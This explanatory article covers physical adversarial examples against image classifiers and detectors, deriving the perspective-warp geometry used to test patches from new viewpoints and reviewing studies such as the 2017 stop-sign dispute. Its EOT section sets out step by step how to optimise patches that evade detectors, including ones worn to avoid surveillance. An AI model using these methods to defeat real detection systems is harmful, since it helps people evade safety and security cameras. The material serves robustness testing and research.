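# Perspective warps as a test of whether physical adversarial examples survive a change of viewpoint

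## What is a physical adversarial example, and why does the camera's position matter?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) likened such inputs to optical illusions for machines. In the digital form, an attacker changes a photograph's pixel values, often by amounts too small for a person to notice, so that a model that had labelled it correctly now mislabels it. A physical adversarial example is a printed pattern or manufactured object that has the same effect when a camera captures it. One common kind is the adversarial patch, a visible printed pattern that the attacker puts on or near an object, for instance on a T-shirt to keep a surveillance system from detecting the wearer.

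An attacker who puts up a printed pattern does not control where the camera will be, whereas one who edits an image file controls every pixel that reaches the model. A printed pattern that works from only one position poses very little threat, so researchers want to test patterns from many positions. Doing this with a real camera is slow, and a common shortcut is to simulate the camera's move with a perspective warp, which maps one pinhole-camera image of a flat surface to another. The tester warps a flat image of the pattern into the shape it would have from the new position, pastes it into a scene and runs the model on the result.

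### From pixels to printed objects

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, locate the difference between digital and physical examples in two extra steps. After computing the pattern, the attacker has to manufacture it, and then a camera has to turn it back into pixels. They write the image that finally reaches the model as

$$x^{p}_{adv} = x + \mathcal{R}(\mathcal{M}(\delta), c)$$

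where $x$ is the clean image, $\delta$ the computed pattern, $\mathcal{M}$ the manufacturing, $\mathcal{R}$ the re-photographing and $c$ the conditions at the moment of capture. (The plus sign is loose for a patch, which covers part of the image instead of adding to it.) Both steps lose information. Printers blur detail and shift colours, and $c$ takes in lighting, weather, blur, distance and view angle. Faint changes to pixels risk disappearing along the way, which is why most physical attacks use bold, patch-like textures.

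The camera's position is one part of $c$. Moving the camera changes where each part of the print appears in the image, whereas brighter light changes only the colours. From farther away, the print covers fewer pixels and its fine detail runs together. From the side, it looks narrower, an effect called foreshortening. At a view angle of 60°, where 0° means the camera is directly in front, a distant patch looks about half as wide as it does head-on. Each view gives the model a different grid of numbers, and a pattern tuned on one grid may have no effect on another.

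How much this matters depends on the kind of model. A classifier returns a label for a whole image, while a detector locates objects anywhere in a scene. For each object, the widely used detector YOLOv3 returns the coordinates of a bounding box, a score for the presence of an object in the box, and a class label, as Răduţoiu, Sperl and colleagues (2023) describe in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Multi-Camera Systems*. An attack on a classifier succeeds when it produces any wrong label or a specific one, depending on the attacker's goal. An attack on a detector may also aim to remove an object from the output, or to make the detector report the patch as an object that isn't there. Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, consider detectors harder to attack, partly because a detector processes the whole scene and can use an object's surroundings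 as well as the object itself.

### How to score an attack

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test images in which the attack achieves its stated goal. For detectors, many studies instead report recall, the share of the objects present that the detector finds. A good attack lowers recall. An invented example shows how much the choice of measure can change the verdict. Twenty people stand in front of two cameras, one head-on and one at 60°. An attacker has designed a patch for the head-on camera, so its picture is the reference view, the one view for which the attack was made or in which the patch was first placed. If the detector finds a person wearing the patch, it also finds that person without it.

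| | Reference view (0°) | Second view (60°) |
|---|---|---|
| People found without the patch | 18 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| People found with the patch | 6 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Recall with the patch | 30% | 40% |
| Success rate, counting every miss | 70% | 60% |
| Success rate, counting only people found before | 67% | 20% |
| Attack gain | 60 points | 10 points |

The detector was already missing half the people from the side, and the patch made it miss only two more, so counting every miss makes the patch seem to have survived the change of view almost intact. Wei and colleagues avoid this error by excluding anything the model got wrong before the attack. *AdvScene* (2026) reports both the raw success rate and the attack gain, which is the success rate minus the rate at which the model fails in the same views without the patch. Tarchoun, Alouani and colleagues (2021), whose *Adversarial Attacks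 in a Multi-view Setting* is the source of the term "reference view", compute recall only over people visible in both the reference view and the view under test. Without this restriction, a person hidden behind a passer-by in the second camera's view could count as a success for the patch.

### The dispute of 2016 and 2017

Researchers began testing changes in viewpoint because of an argument about stop signs. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues digitally perturbed photographs using three methods, printed them, photographed the prints with a phone and fed those pictures to Inception v3, a Google image classifier. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that the classifier still mislabeled a large fraction of them, so many of the perturbations worked even after being printed and photographed.

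Kurakin's team tested their printed adversarial examples under little change in viewpoint. According to *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018), each sheet carried QR codes as guides, and the team warped, cropped and resized every photograph into a square of the original size before classifying it. In this earliest of the experiments, the warp straightened the picture, so the classifier never had to cope with whatever slant the phone had introduced. The views were also close to head-on, and the team did not test rotation, skew, translation or zoom. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) concludes that the prints seem to work only right in front of the camera, with small variations in lighting, distance and angle.

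In July 2017 Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, objected that a car does not stand still in front of a sign. They photographed stop signs 180 times from a car window. For 100 of the photographs they made three perturbed versions each against YOLO, using a simple one-step method (fast sign), a repeated version of it (iterative) and a slower search (L-BFGS). They made the same three versions of another 30 against a traffic-sign classifier that they had trained themselves. Then they printed all the signs, clean and perturbed, on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 m and 1.5 m. The sheets are much smaller than road signs, so these distances stand for a few metres on a real street. YOLO detected the following shares of the printed signs:

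| Printed sign | At 0.5 m | At 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Clean (first 100) | 65% | 28% |
| Fast sign, made against YOLO | 57% | 29% |
| Iterative, made against YOLO | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS, made against YOLO | 34% | 33% |
| Clean (other 30) | 67% | 30% |
| Fast sign, made against the classifier | 47% | 7% |
| Iterative, made against the classifier | 40% | 20% |
| L-BFGS, made against the classifier | 67% | 34% |

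The main evidence comes from the iterative attack on YOLO. Up close, the attack cut the detection rate from 65% to 29%. From 1.5 m, the rate was nearly the same for attacked signs (27%) as for clean ones (28%). Lu and colleagues also computed a "destruction rate", the share of perturbed images that are no longer adversarial once printed and photographed. For this attack, it rose from 32% up close to 86% at 1.5 m.

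The raw miss rate on the attacked signs hardly changed, going from 71% to 73%, but YOLO's miss rate on the clean sign rose to nearly three-quarters at 1.5 m. The pattern's attack gain therefore fell from 36 points to 1, so it was contributing almost nothing at that distance. Poor detection at a distance doesn't explain the whole result, because the fast-sign attack made against the classifier cut detection at 1.5 m from 30% to 7%. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the pattern's coarser texture, which a camera can still resolve from farther away. They say that effectiveness need not fall with distance and that each perturbation has some range at which it works best.

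The team then fixed poster-sized prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times with a camera on the windscreen and YOLO running at two frames per second. The detector rarely misread the perturbed signs. In one run it reported a sports ball for two frames and a stop sign in all the others. They argued that a car taking a running majority vote over its frames would decide correctly.

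The paper's abstract mentions both distances and angles, but its evidence on angle is a single small experiment. With the camera about 20 cm from a poster, YOLO labelled the perturbed sign a toilet for two frames at one capture angle, while it labelled the clean sign a stop sign throughout. The paper acknowledges that this was a simple test and that a comprehensive one remained to be done. The patterns also came from methods that optimise for one fixed image and make no allowance for a moving camera. The experiments could show only that existing patterns were fragile, and the paper left the broader question open: "can one construct examples that are adversarial for many or most viewing conditions?"

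On 17 July 2017, OpenAI's *Robust adversarial inputs* challenged a claim made the previous week about self-driving cars by presenting images that kept fooling a classifier across scales and perspectives. OpenAI agreed that ordinary adversarial patterns are fragile, and gave a more extreme example. Inception v3 had labelled a picture of a cat a desktop computer, but when OpenAI enlarged the picture by a factor of 1.002, the top label was "tabby cat" again. The disagreement was over whether a sturdier pattern could be made deliberately. Athalye and colleagues answered that it could, using Expectation over Transformation, a method that optimises a pattern for its average success over randomly sampled transformations.

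A second exchange that year concerned the difference between classifiers and detectors. Evtimov and colleagues had built altered road signs that misled a sign classifier at high rates in drive-by tests. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, tested the same signs on two detectors, YOLO and Faster RCNN, and both recognised them. Evtimov's team had cropped each frame to the sign before classification. A detector has to find its own box, and cannot do so very accurately, so a pattern must survive errors in the box's position as well as changes in scale, angle and light. In October Lu's team saw no evidence that such patterns existed. In December, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) reported patterns that did fool detectors, but still held that cropping poorly represented how a detector selects its boxes.

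Researchers now routinely test at different distances and angles. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) tested 24 cm patches worn by a person, with 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle, so a ten-point gap between two angles is a difference of two trials. The patches worked best head-on and from 1 to 1.5 m, and acceptably at 30° to either side. For traffic signs, *The Outline of Deception* (2025) found similar success across the angles tested and a decline with distance, much as Lu's group would have expected. Coverage is still uneven, and *AngleRoCL* (2025) criticizes the usual practice of measuring success rates from fixed or limited viewpoints.

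### Many views, and many cameras

A tester can obtain those views in several ways. The easiest is to warp a flat image of the pattern, as Tarchoun and colleagues did to transfer a patch from one surveillance camera's picture to another's. A tester can also build a three-dimensional model of the object and render it from each position, or make the object and photograph it. Athalye and colleagues optimised a turtle's surface on rendered views, then 3D-printed the turtle and took 100 pictures of it from all around.

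"Multi-view robustness" often refers to one moving camera, where the model processes the views one after another. The score is then naturally an average over the views. *VIPA* (2026), which studies patterns projected onto objects, averages over all its test views, 20 of them in one scene. The phrase can also refer to several cameras recording at the same time. Răduţoiu and colleagues placed three webcams in a row, 70 cm apart, to imitate the front cameras of a self-driving car, and connected each to its own detector. They call an attack strong if it deceives all three detectors, weak if it deceives two, and single if it deceives one.

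A patch's average success rate over camera positions does not determine how often it fools several cameras at once. If a patch works from every position left of centre and from none to the right, its success rate is 50% for a camera that sweeps evenly past it. But with two cameras, one on each side, the patch never fools both at once, so the strong-attack rate is zero. Tarchoun and colleagues conclude more generally that an attacker facing a system that combines views has to fool the detector in all of them.

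That conclusion depends on how the system combines its cameras. *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches* (2023) attacked a detector that merges seven camera views in a single network, where each location in one view can draw on all the other views. Attacks succeeded with access to only some of the cameras, and patches covering 0.1% of the seven views' total area reduced detection accuracy to 0%. The weakest-view rule is reasonable when separate detectors check one another's output, but when one network fuses the views, an error in one camera's picture can spread to the rest.

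## When does warping a flat image reproduce a new viewpoint exactly?

A perspective warp puts every point of a printed pattern exactly where a camera in the new position would record it if the print is flat, nothing blocks the view and the camera behaves like an ideal pinhole. Whether each pixel also has the right colour depends on how the software shrinks the picture.

### From one view of a flat surface to another

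In a pinhole camera, all the light passes through a single point on its way to the image. Put the origin at that point, with the $Z$ axis in the direction the camera faces, $X$ to the right and $Y$ downwards. A point at $(X, Y, Z)$ then appears in the image at

$$x = \frac{fX}{Z}, \qquad y = \frac{fY}{Z}$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $x$ and $y$ are pixel distances from the centre of the image. UC Irvine's *The Pinhole Camera* derives these equations from similar triangles. Dividing by $Z$ makes nearby things look bigger.

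The division also loses information about distance. Points at $(X, Y, Z)$ and $(2X, 2Y, 2Z)$ land on the same pixel, so a pixel fixes only a direction. If the camera moves sideways, the nearer point shifts further across the picture, so you can't predict either point's new position from the first picture alone. On a known flat surface this problem disappears, because the line of sight through each pixel meets the surface at only one point.

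Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *HRoPE*, a paper on neural networks that combine several views, turn this into algebra. Write a pixel as $\tilde{x} = (x, y, 1)^\top$, and collect the camera's internal parameters in a matrix

$$K = \begin{bmatrix} f & 0 & c_x \\ 0 & f & c_y \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

where $(c_x, c_y)$ is the point at which the camera's axis meets the image. Let $\mathbf{X}$ be a point's position relative to the first camera, and let a rotation $R$ and a translation $\mathbf{t}$ convert that into its position relative to the second. The two cameras record the point as

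$$z_1 \tilde{x}_1 = K_1 \mathbf{X}, \qquad z_2 \tilde{x}_2 = K_2 (R\mathbf{X} + \mathbf{t})$$

with $z_1$ and $z_2$ the point's depths in front of them. The awkward term is $\mathbf{t}$, which is added to $\mathbf{X}$, so a single matrix can't yet do the whole job. The flat surface supplies what is missing. If $\mathbf{n}$ is the surface's normal (the unit vector perpendicular to it) and $d$ is its perpendicular distance from the first camera, every point on it satisfies $\mathbf{n}^\top \mathbf{X} = d$. The quantity $\mathbf{n}^\top \mathbf{X} / d$ therefore equals 1, and multiplying $\mathbf{t}$ by it changes nothing:

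$$R\mathbf{X} + \mathbf{t} = R\mathbf{X} + \mathbf{t}\,\frac{\mathbf{n}^\top \mathbf{X}}{d} = \left(R + \frac{\mathbf{t}\mathbf{n}^\top}{d}\right)\mathbf{X}$$

Replacing $\mathbf{X}$ with $z_1 K_1^{-1}\tilde{x}_1$ gives the perspective warp, or homography:

$$\tilde{x}_2 \sim H\tilde{x}_1, \qquad H = K_2\left(R + \frac{\mathbf{t}\mathbf{n}^\top}{d}\right)K_1^{-1}$$

The sign $\sim$ means "equal up to a scale factor". The unknown depths affect only that factor, and dividing the result by its third component removes it. A single 3×3 matrix therefore maps every point of the surface from the first picture to the second.

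The warp depends on the translation and the distance only through their ratio $\mathbf{t}/d$, so doubling both the size of the scene and the camera's movement leaves the images unchanged. Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina (2021), in *Patch Attack Invariance*, use this geometry to warp adversarial patches and test them at different angles, and note that the metres in their simulation are arbitrary units.

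Some texts put a minus sign in front of $\mathbf{t}\mathbf{n}^\top/d$ because, as Gao and colleagues explain, they write the surface as $\mathbf{n}^\top \mathbf{X} + d = 0$. Mixing the two conventions gives this term the wrong sign, which in the worked example below would send the centre of the patch to infinity.

### Eight numbers, and what they do

Written out for a single pixel, the warp is

$$x' = \frac{h_{11}x + h_{12}y + h_{13}}{h_{31}x + h_{32}y + h_{33}}, \qquad y' = \frac{h_{21}x + h_{22}y + h_{23}}{h_{31}x + h_{32}y + h_{33}}$$

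The matrix has nine entries, but multiplying all of them by the same nonzero number leaves both fractions unchanged, so only eight are free. *Projective Mappings for Image Warping* (Heckbert, 1999) sets $h_{33}$ to 1, which works unless the warp sends the origin to infinity.

The four entries at the top left ($h_{11}$, $h_{12}$, $h_{21}$ and $h_{22}$) rotate, stretch and skew the picture, with foreshortening represented as a stretch by a factor of less than 1. The entries $h_{13}$ and $h_{23}$ shift it. The remaining two, $h_{31}$ and $h_{32}$, make the denominator vary across the picture, so one side of the patch comes out larger than the other and parallel edges converge. Setting both to zero leaves an affine transformation, which has six parameters and keeps parallel lines parallel. Both kinds of warp keep straight lines straight, but only an affine warp always preserves equal spacing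 along a line.

A homography has eight free numbers, but if the tester knows the size of the patch and the camera's internal parameters, six are enough to describe the view, three for the camera's position and three for its orientation. A tutorial from OpenCV, an open-source computer-vision library, shows that for a flat object, the matrix that takes positions on the object to pixels is proportional to $K[\mathbf{r}_1\ \mathbf{r}_2\ \mathbf{t}]$, where $\mathbf{r}_1$ and $\mathbf{r}_2$ are columns of a rotation matrix. These columns must be perpendicular and equally long, and those two conditions reduce eight free numbers to six. A tester who jitters the four corners of a patch at random will nearly always get a valid homography, but usually one that this camera could not have produced from a square patch. The tester can avoid this by drawing random camera positions and computing $H$ from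 them.

### Finding the matrix from four corners

Often the tester has a photograph and no record of where the camera stood. Four matching points are then enough. Multiplying out the fractions, with $h_{33} = 1$, turns each pair of points into two linear equations:

$$h_{11}x + h_{12}y + h_{13} - h_{31}xx' - h_{32}yx' = x'$$
$$h_{21}x + h_{22}y + h_{23} - h_{31}xy' - h_{32}yy' = y'$$

Four pairs of matching points give eight equations in eight unknowns, which have a single solution if no three of the four points lie on one line. For a patch, the corners are the natural choice. The tester marks where they should appear in the photograph, solves the equations and warps the whole pattern into place.

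Heckbert also gives a direct formula for warping a square, which includes a test for whether the warp is affine. The target corners are numbered $p_0$ to $p_3$ in order around the shape. If $p_0 - p_1 + p_2 - p_3$ is zero in both coordinates, the target is a parallelogram and the warp is affine. Otherwise, the warp needs at least one of the perspective entries.

Four point pairs always fit perfectly, so the fit can't reveal a badly placed corner. Extra pairs provide a check because the equations then usually conflict slightly, and the software looks for the matrix that comes closest to satisfying all of them. Kriegman (2007), in *Homography Estimation*, does this with a singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation whose smallest singular value measures the misfit. How much misplaced corners affect a patch on a real sign has to be measured.

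In theory, the matrix computed from camera positions and the one computed from matching points are the same. An OpenCV tutorial computes both for two photographs of a chessboard, and their entries differ noticeably. The first entry is 0.416 when computed from camera positions and 0.329 when computed from matching points, yet the tutorial describes the two warped pictures as hard to tell apart. The published matrices do give similar results, at least near the middle of the picture, where the first moves the pixel at (320, 240) to about (395, 137) and the second moves it to about (394, 139), some two pixels away. Comparing where two warps put the same points is therefore much more informative than comparing their matrix entries.

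### A patch turned by 60°

Take a patch 0.30 m square, 2 m from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. Head-on it is $1000 \times 0.30 / 2 = 150$ pixels wide. Now turn it 60° about its vertical axis, with the left edge coming towards the camera. Geometrically this is the same as leaving the patch alone and walking the camera around it, 1.73 m to the left and 1 m forward, while keeping the lens pointed at its centre. The ingredients are

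$$R = \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & 0 & -0.866 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0.866 & 0 & 0.5 \end{bmatrix}, \quad \mathbf{t} = \begin{bmatrix} 1.732 \\ 0 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}, \quad \mathbf{n} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}, \quad d = 2$$

The term $\mathbf{t}\mathbf{n}^\top/d$ only changes the third column of $R$, to which it adds 0.866, 0 and 0.5. With pixel positions measured from the centre of the image, the camera matrices then divide the bottom-left entry by 1,000:

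$$H = \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0.000866 & 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

The 0.5 is the foreshortening, equal to the cosine of 60°. The small number in the corner is the perspective entry, equal to the sine of 60° divided by the focal length. It matters despite its size because it is multiplied by a pixel coordinate. On the left edge of the patch, where $x = -75$, the denominator is $1 - 0.065 = 0.935$, so that side becomes $150/0.935 = 160$ pixels tall. On the right edge the denominator is 1.065, so that side becomes $150/1.065 = 141$ pixels tall. The square becomes a trapezoid about 75 pixels wide.

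An affine warp leaves out the perspective entry and produces a rectangle of 75 by 150 pixels. The rectangle's width is nearly right, but its left corners are almost 6 pixels out of place.

A warp can match the patch's outline and still misplace the pattern inside it. The centre line of the turned patch is 40 pixels from its left edge and 35 from its right edge, because the farther half looks narrower. Software that places the corners correctly but spaces the pattern evenly between them would put that line 2.4 pixels too far left. In *Survey of Texture Mapping*, which reviews methods for wrapping pictures around computer-generated objects, Heckbert warns against this even spacing. The correct formula requires a division at every pixel.

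Moving the patch to 10 m makes most of these differences disappear:

| Patch turned by 60° | At 2 m | At 10 m |
|---|---|---|
| Head-on size (pixels) | 150 × 150 | 30 × 30 |
| Width after turning | 75.3 | 15.0 |
| Height of the near side | 160.4 | 30.4 |
| Height of the far side | 140.9 | 29.6 |
| Affine result (width × height) | 75 × 150 | 15 × 30 |
| Largest corner error of the affine warp | 5.8 | 0.2 |

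The matrix $H$ is the same at both distances, but at 10 m the patch extends only 15 pixels to either side of the centre, so the denominator ranges only from 0.987 to 1.013. The affine warp's relative error depends on how much farther away one edge of the patch is than the other, compared with the distance to the whole patch. For a patch of width $w$ at distance $D$ and view angle $\theta$, the warp gets the height of each side wrong by a fraction of roughly $w\sin\theta / (2D)$, which is 6.5% at 2 m and 1.3% at 10 m. The error in pixels falls roughly as the inverse square of the distance, because the patch also shrinks in the picture.

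An error of a fifth of a pixel is too small to matter in most tests, so the affine shortcut is good enough at 10 m. It would be less reliable with a telephoto lens, because a focal length of 5,000 pixels would make the patch 150 pixels wide again at that distance and increase the corner error to about 1.1 pixels.

Yu and Morel (2011), in *ASIFT*, a method for matching photographs taken from very different angles, justify the shortcut more generally. A perspective warp is smooth, so over a small enough area it is nearly affine, just as a short piece of a curve looks straight. Their example is a painting by Paolo Uccello in which the pavement of a room recedes into a strong trapezoid, while each tile is almost a parallelogram. An affine warp therefore approximates the view of a distant patch well, but works less well for a large poster next to the camera.

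### The conditions for exact geometry

The derivation assumed that every point satisfies $\mathbf{n}^\top \mathbf{X} = d$, which holds only on a flat surface. Suppose a crease lifts the centre of the patch 1 cm towards the head-on camera. In the 60° view from 2 m, that point appears 4.3 pixels from where the warp puts it, a noticeable error on a pattern 75 pixels wide. Curved and folding surfaces such as clothing are much further from flat.

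The same effect, known as parallax, means that one warp can't move a whole street scene to a new viewpoint. 3Dflow's *Elements of Computer Vision* shows that a point off the plane is displaced from its warped position by an amount that depends on its distance from the plane and on its depth. The warp-and-paste shortcut, called image-plane simulation because it uses no three-dimensional model of the scene, therefore warps only the patch. But if the camera rotates without moving, $\mathbf{t} = 0$, so the plane drops out of the formula and a single matrix is exact for everything in view, at any depth.

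The camera must also have a clear view of the patch, because a warp only moves pixels and cannot add a pedestrian or lamp post in front of them. The camera must be on the printed side too. At 90°, it lies in the plane of the patch and the pattern collapses into a line. Gao and colleagues note that the matrix has no inverse at this angle. Past 90°, the formula produces a mirror image of the pattern, but a real camera would see the back of the sheet.

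A homography keeps straight lines straight, so it cannot reproduce the distortion of a real lens, which bends them, mostly towards the edges of the frame. The usual remedy is to calibrate the camera and correct the positions of points before computing the warp. Lens distortion may explain part of the disagreement between the two chessboard matrices, because OpenCV accounts for it when estimating the camera's positions but matches the corners in the uncorrected pictures. To imitate an uncorrected frame from a real camera, the tester would also have to add the distortion back after the warp.

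### Why exact geometry does not give exact pixels

Even when all these conditions hold, the warp determines only where each point of the pattern lands. A camera pixel averages the light from a small area. Yu and Morel describe a photograph of a flat object as an ideal, infinitely sharp head-on view that is shifted and warped, blurred by the lens, and then sampled on a grid of pixels. A tester doesn't have that sharp view, only a pattern that is already a grid of pixels. The points of the new grid fall between those of the old one, so the software has to resample the pattern, which means calculating new pixel values.

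Warping a digital image properly takes four steps, which Heckbert's survey lists. The software reconstructs a continuous picture from the original pixels, warps it, filters out any detail too fine for the new grid, and samples it. The filter is easy to leave out because the result may still look plausible without it.

Suppose the patch in the example is a digital file 1,200 pixels square. At 2 m and 60°, one camera pixel covers an area about 14 file pixels wide and 7.5 tall near the left edge, and about 18 by 8.5 near the right edge. Each camera pixel therefore averages roughly 105 to 155 file pixels. The fastest resampling method uses only the nearest file pixel. Bilinear interpolation, a common choice, blends the nearest four, only a few percent of the number the camera would average.

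If the file consisted of alternating black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, a camera would record an almost even grey. Nearest-pixel sampling can't return grey because it only copies black or white pixels, and the copies form broad bands that are not in the pattern. This is aliasing, in which false coarse patterns appear when a grid samples detail too fine for it. Turning the patch makes aliasing worse because an oblique view squeezes the pattern's detail closer together.

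If a view narrows the pattern by a factor $t = 1/\cos\theta$, Yu and Morel first apply a Gaussian blur (a bell-shaped weighted average) in the narrowed direction, with a standard deviation of $0.8\sqrt{t^2 - 1}$ pixels. At 60°, $t$ is 2 and the blur is about 1.4 pixels. They assume that the starting picture came from a camera and already has a blur of 0.8 pixels. A sharp digital file has no blur, so it needs the full $0.8t$, where $t$ is now the total shrinkage in each direction. The 1,200-pixel file shrinks about 16-fold across and 8-fold down, so it needs blurs of about 13 file pixels across and 6 down.

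A single round blur would leave aliasing in one direction or remove too much detail in the other. A perspective warp also shrinks the far side of the patch more than the near side, so the ideal filter changes shape across the patch, as Heckbert notes in his survey. A simpler option is to warp the pattern onto a much finer grid than the camera's and average it down, although very fine patterns may need an extremely fine grid.

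An adversarial pattern may depend on the lost detail to work. According to *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), rescaling a patch, whether digitally or by moving the camera, mixes neighbouring colours and weakens the attack. *Ti-Patch* (2024), which attacks models that rate video quality, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels while optimising the pattern, because printing and photographing also lose fine detail.

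*We Can Always Catch You* (2021) describes a patch that worked as a digital image but failed once printed. A patch optimised with a simulated capture did work in the real world. The simulation blurred the patch slightly but also darkened it by 30 levels in each colour channel (on a scale of 0 to 255) to match the dimmer look of prints, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from the blur.

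A test without proper filtering is therefore likely to overstate how well patterns that depend on fine detail survive, because it passes sharp contrasts to the model that a camera would have averaged away. The bias grows with distance and view angle, which are the conditions being tested. It may not always favour the attacker, because aliasing can also scramble a pattern that a camera would have recorded faithfully. Both problems affect coarse patterns less, which fits the explanation Lu's team gave for the one stop-sign perturbation that kept working at 1.5 m.

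Filtering cannot help when the tester warps a photograph taken at 60° to a head-on view, which stretches 75 pixels of width to 150. Every point is in the right place, but the fine detail that the camera averaged away at 60° is gone, so the result is softer than a real head-on photograph. A pattern that fails in such a picture might still work in front of a real camera, so a head-on or close-up original makes a better starting point.

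## How is a pattern scored over many simulated viewpoints?

Each perspective warp simulates one viewpoint, so scoring a pattern requires many warps. The tester has to decide which viewpoints to sample, how often to sample each kind, and how to combine thousands of hits and misses into a score. A common starting point is Expectation over Transformation (EOT), the method Athalye's team used to answer the sceptics of 2017. EOT is a way of making attacks, but the average it optimises over transformations can also be used as a score.

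### Optimising for an average

Suppose an attacker has full access to a classifier and can compute the probability $P(y|x)$ that it gives to label $y$ for image $x$. In an ordinary attack, the attacker picks a wrong label $y_t$ and searches for an altered image $x'$, close to the original $x$, that makes $\log P(y_t|x')$ as large as possible. The attacker optimizes for only one view of the image, so a tiny change, like the 0.2% enlargement of OpenAI's cat image, can make the attack fail.

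EOT replaces the single image with a distribution $T$ of transformations. Each transformation $t$ turns the pattern into a picture that the model might receive, and the attacker maximises an average over them:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y_t \mid t(x')) - \lambda\, d(t(x'), t(x))\big]$$

$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}$ means the average over random draws from $T$. $d$ measures how different the altered and original images look after the same transformation, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the attacker penalises that difference. Athalye and colleagues measure $d$ in a colour space whose distances roughly match the differences people see. An attacker who makes a patch can drop the penalty, because a patch need not be subtle.

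Nobody can calculate the average over every possible transformation, so the attacker estimates it a few draws at a time:

1. Draw a batch of random transformations from $T$.
2. Apply each one to the current pattern and run the model on the resulting pictures.
3. For each picture, compute the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the pattern raise the objective fastest.
4. Average the gradients, move the pattern a small step in that direction, and start again with a new batch.

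The third step requires converting the gradient for the picture's pixels into a gradient for the pattern's pixels. Athalye's team write each two-dimensional transformation as $t(x) = Ax + b$, where $x$ is the list of the pattern's pixel values. The matrix $A$ records how much each pattern pixel contributes to each picture pixel, and $b$ is the part that does not depend on the pattern. The gradient for the pattern is then $A^\top$ times the gradient for the picture. If a picture pixel is a blend of 70% of one pattern pixel and 30% of its neighbour, it passes 70% of its gradient to the first and 30% to the second.

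A perspective warp also has this form. The division in its formula acts on positions, which are fixed once the tester has drawn a camera position, and the colours still blend linearly. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019), which attacked person detectors with printed patches, likewise requires that a gradient can pass back to the patch through every simulated effect.

Careless resampling causes problems here too. When the 1,200-pixel patch file from the earlier example shrinks to about 75 by 150 pixels, bilinear interpolation reads only about 3% of the file, so the rest gets no gradient from that draw.

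### What the two-dimensional experiment tested

To score a finished pattern, Athalye's team draw new transformations and count how often the classifier returns the target label. They call this share the adversariality. It is the attack success rate for an attack that aims at one specific label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[C(t(x'), y_t)\big]$$

where $C$ is 1 if the classifier returns $y_t$ and 0 otherwise. This is close to the quantity that the attacker optimised, but not identical. Halving the target's probability from 2% to 1% lowers the logarithm by 0.69, while a fall from 90% to 80% lowers it by only 0.12. The optimisation therefore works hard on the views in which the attack is weakest, even when the improvement is too small to change the label and so adds nothing to the score.

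For the two-dimensional experiment, the team took the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, a standard collection of labelled photographs. For each image, they chose a random target label and made one adversarial example against Inception v3. They then tested each example under 1,000 random transformations. Each transformation rescaled the image by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4, rotated it by up to 22.5° in either direction, moved it anywhere within the frame, changed its brightness slightly and added some noise.

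| Average over 1,000 transformations | Original images | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier returns the correct label | 70.0% | 0.9% |
| Classifier returns the target label | 0.01% | 96.4% |

The standard deviation across the adversarial examples was only 4.4 percentage points, so the high average did not depend on a few easy images. Lu's group had asked whether a pattern could be made to work under many viewing conditions, and these results showed that it could for the conditions tested.

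But the million test pictures were only scaled, rotated and translated. These transformations cover only part of the affine family because they resize a picture equally in both directions. None of the pictures contained foreshortening or converging edges, so the 96.4% is no evidence of how well the pattern works from a camera 30° to one side. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* notes that viewing angles may differ, but its random transformations also leave out these effects. They are rotation by up to 20°, scaling, noise, and changes in brightness and contrast.

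The team also sampled the test transformations from the distribution used for optimisation. Results on new samples show that the pattern did not depend on particular random numbers, but not how it behaves outside the chosen ranges. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that EOT gives no guarantees there. An attacker can widen the ranges, and can even extend the method to three-dimensional objects by replacing the warp with a renderer, but a wider range generally requires a larger and more visible alteration.

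A short list of fixed angles is riskier still. *AngleRoCL* compares its own method, which learns a text prompt for an image generator, with patches optimised pixel by pixel. The pixel-optimised patches did well at the angles used in training and poorly at others, so a tester who scored them only at the training angles would have missed the problem. *VIPA* distinguishes training views from test views, with 18 training views and 20 test views in one of its scenes.

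### Random corners or random cameras

To include perspective in such a test, the tester must generate random warps. Moving each corner of the patch by a random amount takes a few lines of code and no knowledge of the camera, but it usually produces shapes that the camera could not have recorded from a square patch, and these can be hard to spot.

In the earlier example, the patch appears head-on as a square 150 pixels wide to a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. If the square's bottom-right corner moves 15 pixels right and 15 pixels down, we can calculate from $H$ that this camera could record the new shape only from a diamond-shaped print with corners of 72° and 108°, even though the shape looks like the result of a mild change of view.

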